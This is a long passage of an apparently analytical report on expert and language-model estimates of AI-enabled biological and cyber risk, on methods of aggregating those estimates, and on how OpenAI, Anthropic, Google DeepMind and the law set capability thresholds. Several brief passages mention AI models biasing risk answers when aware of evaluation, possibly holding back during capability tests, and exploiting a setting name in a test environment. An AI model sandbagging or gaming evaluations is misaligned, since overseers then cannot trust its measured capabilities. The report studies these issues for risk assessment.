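Part of the gap remains unexplained. The standing panel's experts thought that if a harm event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by their 62% probability of an event by 2050 gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. Any single event that met the MIT study's thresholds for deaths or financial losses would also meet the standing panel's, and the standing panel's question covered every way in which AI could cause harm. Its figure should therefore be higher than the MIT panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone, but it is lower.

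The MIT panel may have included intangible harm or added up many small losses, and either would help explain the difference. If neither is enough, the MIT panel was more worried, which would not be surprising. Its members work on AI risk and rated the dangers they knew best, while the standing panel includes many economists and computer scientists who do not work on AI risk. Huemer's objection to Lugar's survey, that worried people become security experts, applies much more strongly to the MIT panel.

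Disagreement inside a single panel can be larger than any of these differences. When the laboratory trial's 77 forecasters answered the same question about a human-caused outbreak, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts agreed fairly well about typical harm but disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Disagreement was greater about dangerous capabilities, which have almost no history to start from, than about risks with a history, such as cybercrime.

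### Three ways to average

A panel that disagrees this much can produce quite different headline figures from the same answers. Suppose three experts put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, the quartiles of those 77 forecasts. The median is the middle answer, 0.3%. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three:

(0.005% + 0.3% + 1%) / 3 = 0.435%

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product:

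(0.005 × 0.3 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.11, or 0.11%

The highest of the three averages is almost four times the lowest. They also respond differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Answers | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.3% | 0.435% | 0.11% |
| 0.005%, 0.3%, 10% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 0.25% |
| 0.0005%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.3% | 0.43% | 0.05% |
| 0%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.3% | 0.43% | 0% |

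None of these changes affects the median. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answer, while an answer ten times lower shifts the geometric mean by the same factor as one ten times higher. In the last row, one expert says the event is impossible, which makes the geometric mean zero whatever the others say.

The right way to combine the estimates depends on what the disagreement represents. Suppose the experts hold rival theories, only one of which is right, and a regulator thinks each is equally likely. The chance of an epidemic is then one-third of 0.005%, plus one-third of 0.3%, plus one-third of 1%, which is the arithmetic mean. This was roughly the situation in SaferAI's pilot, where one group believed that hacking puzzles resemble real attacks and the other did not. Cooke's method also takes an arithmetic mean, but with unequal weights.

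The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts share a theory and each makes random errors in applying it. Suppose the true risk is 0.1%, and two experts multiply the same list of factors. One gets 1%, ten times too high, and the other gets 0.01%, ten times too low. Their geometric mean is 0.1%, while their arithmetic mean is about 0.5%. Errors in risk models do tend to multiply like this. But experts on AI and biology disagree about much more than calculations, which weakens the case for the geometric mean.

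For most safety decisions the arithmetic mean is the natural choice, because expected harm is proportional to probability. If the epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths a year is 435 by the arithmetic mean, 300 by the median and 114 by the geometric mean. If a regulator's risk threshold were 0.4% a year, the arithmetic mean would exceed it, while the median and geometric mean would fall below it.

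The weakness of the arithmetic mean is that it counts careless high answers as much as careful ones. Many people write 1% when they mean "very unlikely", and 50% when they mean "I don't know". On a panel of 77, a single answer of 50% adds 0.65 percentage points to the mean, more than twice the median forecast. Such answers probably help explain why the mean of Lugar's five-year forecasts was about twice the median. An organiser can recalculate the mean without the highest few answers. If the mean falls sharply, the result depends on a few people, and it would be worth asking for their reasons before acting on the result or discarding it.

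The median best describes what a typical panellist thinks, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses it for that purpose. The MIT study reports means. If, hypothetically, 60% of its 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks had answered 5%, another 25% had answered 30% and the remaining 15% had answered 70%, the mean would be 21% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues do describe sharp disagreement about catastrophe, so part of the gap between the two large panels may come from the choice of average rather than from definitions or beliefs.

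### What a median leaves out

Adding the medians for separate risks also doesn't give the median for the total risk. Suppose one expert sees a 1% risk from biology and none from cyberattacks, a second sees the reverse, and a third sees no risk from either. The median is zero for each risk, but the median for the two together is 1%, because two of the three experts put the total at 1%. Someone who reads only the separate medians would conclude that the panel sees no danger.

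The spread of answers is often a more useful finding than the published median, which does not show it. A median of 0.3% could come from 77 people who all said about 0.3%, or from two camps, one close to zero and the other close to 1%. More research might not change much in the first case, but in the second it would be worth finding out what the camps disagree about.

It also leaves out how unsure each expert is. Across all the questions in the standing panel's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from experts' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. One typical expert's range is only about 70% as wide as the range that includes both sources, because width grows with the square root of the variation. The spread of best guesses alone is too narrow by about the same amount.

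Quartiles recover some of this. With quartiles of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, a quarter of the panel said at least 1%, the next quarter at least 0.3% and the next at least 0.005%, so the arithmetic mean must be at least about 0.33%. The quartiles don't limit how high the mean could be, because they give only the lowest answer in the top quarter, and that quarter would account for most of the expected harm. Fully solving the problem requires publishing every anonymous answer. Saeri and colleagues have done this for the MIT study, so anyone who prefers a median can calculate it.

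## Language models as simulated experts

Disagreement among experts on AI risk is hard to study because panels are hard to assemble. Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 specialists, who said that a useful estimate takes deep knowledge of a field such as biology or hacking as well as an understanding of AI, and that few people have both. Murray and colleagues say that one attack scenario can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work. The results also go out of date quickly, since there is rarely money to call the panel back when a new AI model comes out.

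Several groups have therefore turned to simulated experts, which take much less time and money. SaferAI's ransomware study took nine people weeks or months. Lorenz and Fritz repeated it with two language models, and each run took about 11 minutes. One model cost $11 and the other $76.

### SaferAI's five personas

SaferAI's nine attack scenarios needed thousands of estimates. Where there was no human panel, Murray and colleagues used estimates from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get a variety of views, they gave it five personas, each an imaginary cybersecurity specialist with a particular background and way of working. One was a "red team operator", who attacks large companies at their request to test their defences and cares about what works in practice.

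Each prompt contained a persona, the baseline figures for one factor in the scenario, and the hardest benchmark task that the attackers' AI could solve. It then took the model through these steps:

1. Break the task into the steps needed to solve it and judge how hard they are.
2. Consider what an AI system with that level of ability could do for an attacker.
3. Give a first estimate.
4. Put a range around it and consider what the range implies.
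5. Give a final estimate.

There was only one round, because a second made little difference in early trials. One human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

SaferAI also ran the procedure on the ransomware scenario to compare the results with the human panel's. The simulated experts' estimates of the probability that each step of the attack succeeds were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

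Those gaps multiply, so if the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the loss per attack are each half the human figure, expected harm is an eighth of the human estimate. If each is 70% lower, it is about a thirty-seventh. In the full ransomware model, the increase in total risk estimated by human experts was in places more than ten times the simulated estimate, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated figures for total risk may be systematically too low, which would affect the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated.

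The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and they were more certain, especially about very capable AI. The humans gave more weight to extreme outcomes when asked about more capable AI, which is sensible because nobody has yet seen what criminals do with such systems. The simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

Some of their estimates were also inconsistent because they fell as the tasks got harder. The prompt said the attackers' AI could solve the named task and every easier one, so an AI that could solve a harder task should never help them less. The humans mostly avoided this inconsistency, possibly because they saw all the tasks at once.

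The human estimates may themselves be wrong. The nine experts disagreed widely about the same quantities, so a simulated estimate 70% below their average may still be close to one expert's estimate.

### Testing simulated experts on known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers, much as Cooke's method tests people with seed questions. Their method, Scalable Delphi (published February 2026), also uses five personas, but a language model mediator summarises the first answers and reasons before the panel estimates again. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

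The questions came from three hacking benchmarks with published scores for between 10 and 23 AI agents. Lorenz and Fritz hid one score, gave the panel the other scores along with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. They ran the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the model and benchmark. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. The panellists' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

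Lorenz and Fritz then tested whether the estimates depended on knowing the names of the agents and the benchmark. With both hidden, the correlation on Cybench was −0.22, no better than chance. With both restored, it was 0.97. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, which could mean that the models had memorised the scores. To check, Lorenz and Fritz asked for each agent's Cybench score with no other information. The errors were 13 to 19 points, compared with less than 5 when the panel had the other scores, so memory alone cannot explain the result.

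These results are good, but the questions were easy because the panels could estimate one agent's score from those of similar agents. On one benchmark, the largest errors came where the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had been shown. Nearly all questions about future AI risk likewise concern systems more capable than any the panel has seen. The panels also answered in a single round, so the test did not measure whether the mediator's feedback helps.

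### Which humans, and which model

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with three human ones. In SaferAI's March 2025 pilot, two groups had disagreed about how much hacking puzzles reveal about real attacks. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the group that saw more danger by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. In SaferAI's own tests, its simulated experts had been closer to the more conservative humans. The two sets of simulated experts appear to agree with opposite sides of the dispute, and neither result helps to settle who was right.

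In the ransomware study, both simulated panels came close to the humans on probabilities and diverged on counts. These are the median answers for the most capable AI in the study:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives about 12,000 attacks a year for the humans, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus 4.1. Both simulated panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a limited market, but Opus 4.1 expected AI to bring in far more newcomers. SaferAI's simulated experts had given lower figures than the humans for such quantities, so no single correction would make simulated panels match human ones.

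The third comparison was with a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For strong warming by 2050, the specialists' median was 120 millimetres and both simulated medians were about 65. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made since 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. They don't claim the new figures are better, but being able to repeat a study in minutes when new evidence arrives is an advantage over a human panel.

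### False agreement

A human panel's spread shows roughly how uncertain the experts are as a group. A simulated panel's spread may only show the small differences between its personas. In the first round of the ransomware study, changing only the persona moved an estimate by 2.4 percentage points, while changing only the language model moved it by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between language models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the disagreement between language models, because the final spread is too narrow.

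Feedback can make a panel worse, as happened on a question about the average ransom paid. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human panel started from $550,000, as intended. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas started from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000 and so wrongly averages in the victims who pay nothing. The fifth persona in the Opus 4.1 panel correctly started from $550,000 and answered $575,000 for the least capable AI. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, this persona lowered its answer to $275,000 and explained that it had been an outlier.

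Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. They present this as a benefit of simulated panels, whose reasoning can be inspected and whose questions can be repeated easily. That is fair, but they knew where to look because a human panel had already answered the question. The Opus 4.1 panel's written explanations, which are what readers would normally see, did not mention the calculation.

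### The automated risk dashboard

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard of forecasts made entirely by language models. It reports the unweighted median forecast of four of the highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The table compares their forecasts from 10 September with those of the institute's human experts, who answered similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity.

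| Catastrophe | Four language models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The language models gave higher estimates than the experts throughout and attributed a larger share of the risk to AI. For risk by 2050, dividing the median AI-attributed estimate by the median total estimate gives a share of about 70% for the models and a little under half for the experts.

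Changing one answer can substantially shift a median of four. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the forecasts ran from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of 6% is the average of the middle two, so both must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. If a new model replaced any of the three higher ones and also answered 1.5%, the median would fall to between 3% and 4.5%, even if the actual risk had not changed. Because the dashboard uses the top models of the day, its headline figure may move because the panel has changed.

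It also covers human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. The announcement gives figures only for global catastrophes, and the rest are on the dashboard. The epidemic forecasts are not comparable with the 2025 biosecurity survey's 0.3% a year, because they count cumulative harm, and economic damage or illness can count instead of deaths.

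The models also make conditional forecasts. Their median prediction for the best score on the capabilities index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise an estimate of 0.47% to about 0.67%. As with human panels, the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase the extra capability would cause.

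### Accuracy on questions with answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's main argument for trusting these forecasts is that AI systems have become accurate forecasters. It runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems' predictions of real events once the outcomes are known. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of every model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

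ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, and AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. Market questions come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Its accuracy on both kinds combined was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (*p* = 0.41).

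The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The institute extrapolates from them and says this becomes less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the people in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the baseline is old. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that claims of parity could still reflect statistical noise or leakage, where a system sees information from after the forecast date. Leakage is less of a worry for ForecastBench because it scores submissions on questions that resolve later.

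Market questions have another weakness as a test of judgement, because forecasters are given the current market price and can score well by staying near it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Forecasters estimating the chance of a deliberate epidemic have no comparable market price to guide them.

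Good scores on ordinary questions are also weak evidence of accuracy on small probabilities. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better, and the best model in the earlier update averaged 0.101. If an event has a true probability of 0.3%, a forecaster who says 1.5% will score worse than one who says 0.3% by an average of (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.000144, per question. That is about one seven-hundredth of the best model's average score, so a system could be wrong by a factor of five about every rare event and still rank near the top.

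Superforecasters surveyed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* said that AI does well when data are plentiful and poorly on geopolitical questions with sparse data. Data on biological terrorism are extremely sparse. The dashboard's four models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, also differ from the systems that the institute names as having reached parity, which come from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system combines several models with searches for recent information.

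### Echoes and conflicts of interest

Language models learn from published text, including earlier risk estimates. If a simulated panel gives a 0.3% chance of an epidemic because the model learned that figure from the 2025 survey, its agreement with the survey is not new evidence. The model may also have learned the figure without its caveats, just as most documents that quoted Lugar's survey left out its caveats.

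The tests by Lorenz and Fritz partly answer this objection. Their panels responded to the evidence they were given, and in the ice-sheet study their estimate was half the human median even though the human results had been public for years. But those panels had detailed briefings, and there is little evidence to put in a briefing about the chance that someone will try to start an epidemic. A model estimating that chance may be more likely to fall back on published numbers. Human experts also read one another's estimates, so any two panels are probably less independent than they look.

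Another worry is that language models are judging the risks of language models. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the simulated estimates, and its Cybench score helped set the level of "state-of-the-art" AI in the scenarios. Jackson and colleagues warn that models may give biased answers, perhaps strategically, as they become more aware of being evaluated. The results so far show no consistent bias in AI's favour. Sonnet 4.5's estimates were lower than the human panel's, but those of Opus 4.1 and the dashboard's models were higher. However, none of these studies was designed to detect such a bias. A simple test could have models from several developers estimate the risk from each developer's products.

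The workshop participants disagreed about simulated experts. Some worried that the method is new and lacks evidence of accuracy, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether it could replace human panels, which are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues, who include Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, consider recent results promising but note that the human panels used for comparison disagree among themselves. They add that policymakers may trust a human panel more even if a simulated one is as accurate. They favor using simulated experts within a structured process with human oversight. Murray and colleagues argue that simulated experts need only match human forecasters to be useful, because simulated experts are much cheaper.

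Simulated experts seem adequate for estimating the probability that a single step in an attack succeeds. For the number of attackers, organisers could put the same question to several language models and spend their experts' time where the answers differ most, starting with the gap between 27 and 175 gangs. Comparing models would not catch every mistake, because GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 misread the ransom question in the same way, and only the human answers showed that something was wrong.

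## What the estimates contributed to capability thresholds

Panels of people and language models have produced many estimates of AI-enabled risk. Developers could use these to set capability thresholds, the levels at which a model needs added safeguards, but company documents show little sign that they have. The documents mostly describe less formal expert advice. Some estimates also came too late to influence the thresholds. Those OpenAI was still using in September 2026 date from April 2025, three months before the Forecasting Research Institute published its survey of biosecurity experts.

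### How OpenAI chose its thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for both biology and cybersecurity. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work itself.

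OpenAI set these levels through a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and, "where appropriate", on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. A group of company leaders then approves the result. Each threshold is supposed to mark a meaningful increase in the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition doesn't include a figure for how large an increase in probability counts as meaningful.

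Consultation across the industry has been similarly informal. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest AI developers, is based on discussions with specialists from companies, universities and government. It reports broad agreement on one biological threshold, which a model crosses when it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The Forum admits that nobody has defined "significantly", so each developer has to judge for itself. Developers also use different baselines. In May 2025 Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, while OpenAI used the tools available in 2021. If online resources improved in between, the same model would show more uplift against OpenAI's baseline.

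Experts who have met to discuss thresholds directly have tended to agree on what form they should take without giving numbers. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* summarises a workshop of about 25 specialists, held alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The participants filled in questionnaires beforehand and discussed risk thresholds, among other subjects. They strongly supported "if-then" rules, which tie a concrete trigger to a response agreed in advance, but the summary contains no probabilities.

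### Where the cut-off scores come from

OpenAI needs tests with cut-off scores to apply its biological thresholds. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, shows where the cut-offs for the High level came from. The last column counts a model's refusals as correct answers, since a refusal can hide an ability.

| Test | Source of the cut-off | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, with refusals as correct |
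|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology test | 80th percentile of 36 virologists (approximate) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | Experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

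These cut-offs are based on how well experts did on a test, not on anyone's judgment of risk, and using an 80th percentile instead of a median is only a convention. Astra passed three of the four, one of them only because refusals counted as correct. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution and says further laboratory trials may change that conclusion. This is reasonable, because beginners in the 2025 trial got much less practical help from AI than would be expected from the test scores.

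The 2025 panel's forecast used the same virology test but a higher bar, the score of the best of the five teams, which o3 matched with 44%. OpenAI's cut-off is 31%, which o1 had already passed in December 2024. A model can therefore pass OpenAI's cut-off without meeting the condition for the panel's 1.5% forecast. Passing this test also doesn't by itself mean that a model has reached OpenAI's High level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's models were still approaching that level in June 2025, two months after o3 came out.

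Human scores are less useful at the Critical level, where the concern is that a model could do things that few people can. OpenAI uses four tests of whether a model can predict the results of laboratory experiments, and it chose the cut-offs for three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts. Astra fell short of all four cut-offs. On one of the three tests, it scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60, where a perfect prediction would score 1. OpenAI had used a survey of 20 experts for two older tests that it was retiring.

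These surveys are the closest that OpenAI's published thresholds come to structured elicitation. Fourteen people is within the 10 to 20 that Hemming and colleagues recommend. OpenAI reports the cut-offs but not the experts' individual answers or how widely they differed, and it doesn't describe any feedback between rounds. The experts also judged what test score should cause concern, not how much harm would follow. Two of them could agree on 0.60 even if one thought a model with that score would make an epidemic ten times more likely and the other thought it would make almost no difference.

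A cut-off is also only as good as its test. In one of the retired tests, the model had to pick out the working designs from a set of five without being told how many there were. Some early versions of the model inferred from the name of a setting in the test environment that there was only one.

### The evidence for "Critical" in cybersecurity

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level in any area. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded that Astra had reached it.

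A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. OpenAI offered three kinds of evidence:

- Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark, though OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in its training data.
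- On a replacement set of 20 more recent flaws, it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
- In tests led by experts, it broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

The system card adds other benchmarks and outside testing by a firm called Irregular.

This reasoning uses no estimate of the probability of an attack or the losses from one. That is not a weakness for the question OpenAI was asking, because testing whether a model can break into a hardened browser is better than forecasting it. Some judgement was still necessary, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples are browsers and operating systems. OpenAI presumably thought that a model able to break those could break others.

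Estimates would have been more useful for the next decision, which was whether to release Astra. OpenAI released the model because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and at first it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. Deciding whether a risk is small enough requires some idea of how large it is and how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI published no figure for either.

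Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review at each stage of development and new "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. A safety case could easily include a panel's estimate of the remaining risk, though so far OpenAI has emphasised monitoring, containment and evidence about how its models behave.

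### Anthropic's multiples and Google DeepMind's "expected harm"

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of the three companies' thresholds and found that Anthropic had none for cybersecurity. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had put off defining one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI treated the model as High and restricted access to it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but no threshold in Anthropic's policy applied.

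Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Under its April 2026 policy, a developer must make "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. This requirement concerns probability, which the 2025 panel estimated, but the policy does not define how large an increase is significant. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It also acknowledged that many existing models already give the "significant help" described in the upper threshold, if the wording is taken literally, and said it would probably revise that wording.

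The closest thing to a numerical threshold in Anthropic's biological assessments is a ratio from its uplift trials. According to Anterola and colleagues, protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as without it. With Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, the ratio was 1.97, just below the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues give no reason for the choice of 2. The results came from small samples and have no confidence intervals, so the difference between the two ratios may be due to chance. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful, though the model may have recognised that it was being tested and held back.

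A ratio of scores also differs from a ratio of risks. Suppose protocols score 30 out of 100 without AI and 60 with it. The doubling turns failure into success if a protocol needs a score of 50 to work in a laboratory, but changes nothing if it needs 90. Experts could estimate how the chance of success depends on the score, much as SaferAI's pilot panel estimated what solving hacking puzzles means for real attacks.

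Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold, because its cyber and biological thresholds both refer to uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Applying this phrase literally requires estimates of probability and severity, but the wording contains no number for either. In November 2025 the company assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below the biological threshold.

### The legal lines at 50 deaths and $1 billion

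California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to address catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues summarise these as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident. The table compares this threshold with the companies' wording.

| Limit | Harm | Probability |
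|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A "meaningful" increase |
| Anthropic, biological and chemical | "Catastrophic" harm | No "significant" increase |
| Google DeepMind, biological and cyber | Harm at "severe scale" | "Additional expected harm" |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No figure |

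An expert panel could not have set the legal threshold on its own. Panellists can estimate how often AI will contribute to an incident that kills more than 50 people, but the number of deaths that should concern a legislature is a political choice. The threshold also sets an exchange rate between lives and money, as do the definitions in the large surveys. Treating $1 billion as equivalent to 50 deaths implies a rate of $20 million per death, 200 times the rate in the MIT study's definition of a catastrophe.

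Companies can use more than one definition of catastrophe at once. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but below the severity OpenAI had in mind for its own thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, adopts SB 53's 50-death line and acknowledges that the company's other framework may define catastrophe differently. The legal line also has limited force because, according to Anterola and colleagues, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for missing a standard common to all developers.

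Elicitation could most easily become routine under the EU's Code, because it asks for "state of the art" methods. In its document for the Code, OpenAI states that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over AI. It lists its sources as model evaluations, literature reviews, market analyses, incident investigations and consultation with internal and external experts. It doesn't list forecasting surveys or structured panels. The section on risk analysis doesn't include the estimates, and the upper tiers for biology and cybersecurity mostly repeat the High and Critical descriptions. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is doing more systematic work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the EU AI Act, and SaferAI is responsible for the risk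 modelling.

### Converting a probability into expected deaths

In the 2025 survey, the median estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. Expected deaths are therefore at least 300 a year (0.003 × 100,000) at the baseline and at least 1,500 a year (0.015 × 100,000) with the AI, a difference of at least 1,200 a year.

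The 1,200 expected deaths a year can't be compared directly with the 50 deaths in SB 53, because the first is an average over possible years and the second is the size of a single incident, regardless of its probability. In more than 98 years out of 100 there would be no such epidemic, and in the others it would kill at least 100,000 people. If AI medical advice instead contributed to one death in each of 1,200 separate incidents a year, expected deaths would be the same, but no incident would come near the legal threshold. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 60 people would add only 0.006 expected deaths a year, but the accident would count as a catastrophe under SB 53.

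A fairer comparison would be with the annual probability of any AI-enabled incident that kills more than 50 people. The survey gives only part of that figure, because it leaves out attacks that kill between 51 and 100,000 people, which are probably more likely than larger ones. The law also sets no maximum probability to compare the full figure with.

If a regulator accepted at most 100 additional expected deaths a year from AI-enabled epidemics, the maximum added probability would be 0.1 percentage points. The survey's increase without safeguards is 1.2 points, 12 times that maximum. With safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders, the experts' median estimate was 0.4%, which is 0.1 points above the baseline and exactly at the limit. A regulator who accepted only 50 deaths would have to reject the AI even with those safeguards. A survey of virologists cannot show which limit is right, because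 that depends on how much the public values the benefits of AI, including new medicines, against the risk.

Setting a limit also involves deciding whether 100,000 deaths in a single epidemic are worse than the same number spread over many small accidents, which an expected total treats as equal. Another choice is whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them together. The 1.2 points apply to a world in which AI has the ability, whoever built it. Five developers with an allowance of 100 deaths each could together add 500. But if several companies already sell equally capable models, withdrawing one might hardly reduce the risk, and its developer will argue that its own contribution is close to zero. OpenAI's framework allows for other developers' behaviour in this way, under the name "marginal risk".

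The conversion also shows that a multiple, such as Anthropic's factor of 2, cannot be a risk threshold by itself, because the number of added deaths depends on the baseline. The middle half of the laboratory trial forecasters' baselines ran from 0.005% to 1%. Doubling the risk adds five expected deaths a year at the lower baseline and 1,000 at the higher one.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that every company would have to meet. For misuse of AI, they translate each company's wording into expected harm, calculated from the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. They then multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Public access through a programming interface counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and a model that anyone can download may count as more. The same model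 can therefore be acceptable inside a company but unacceptable as a download, which a threshold based only on ability wouldn't account for.

The cybersecurity calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It finds that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To bring the added cost below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

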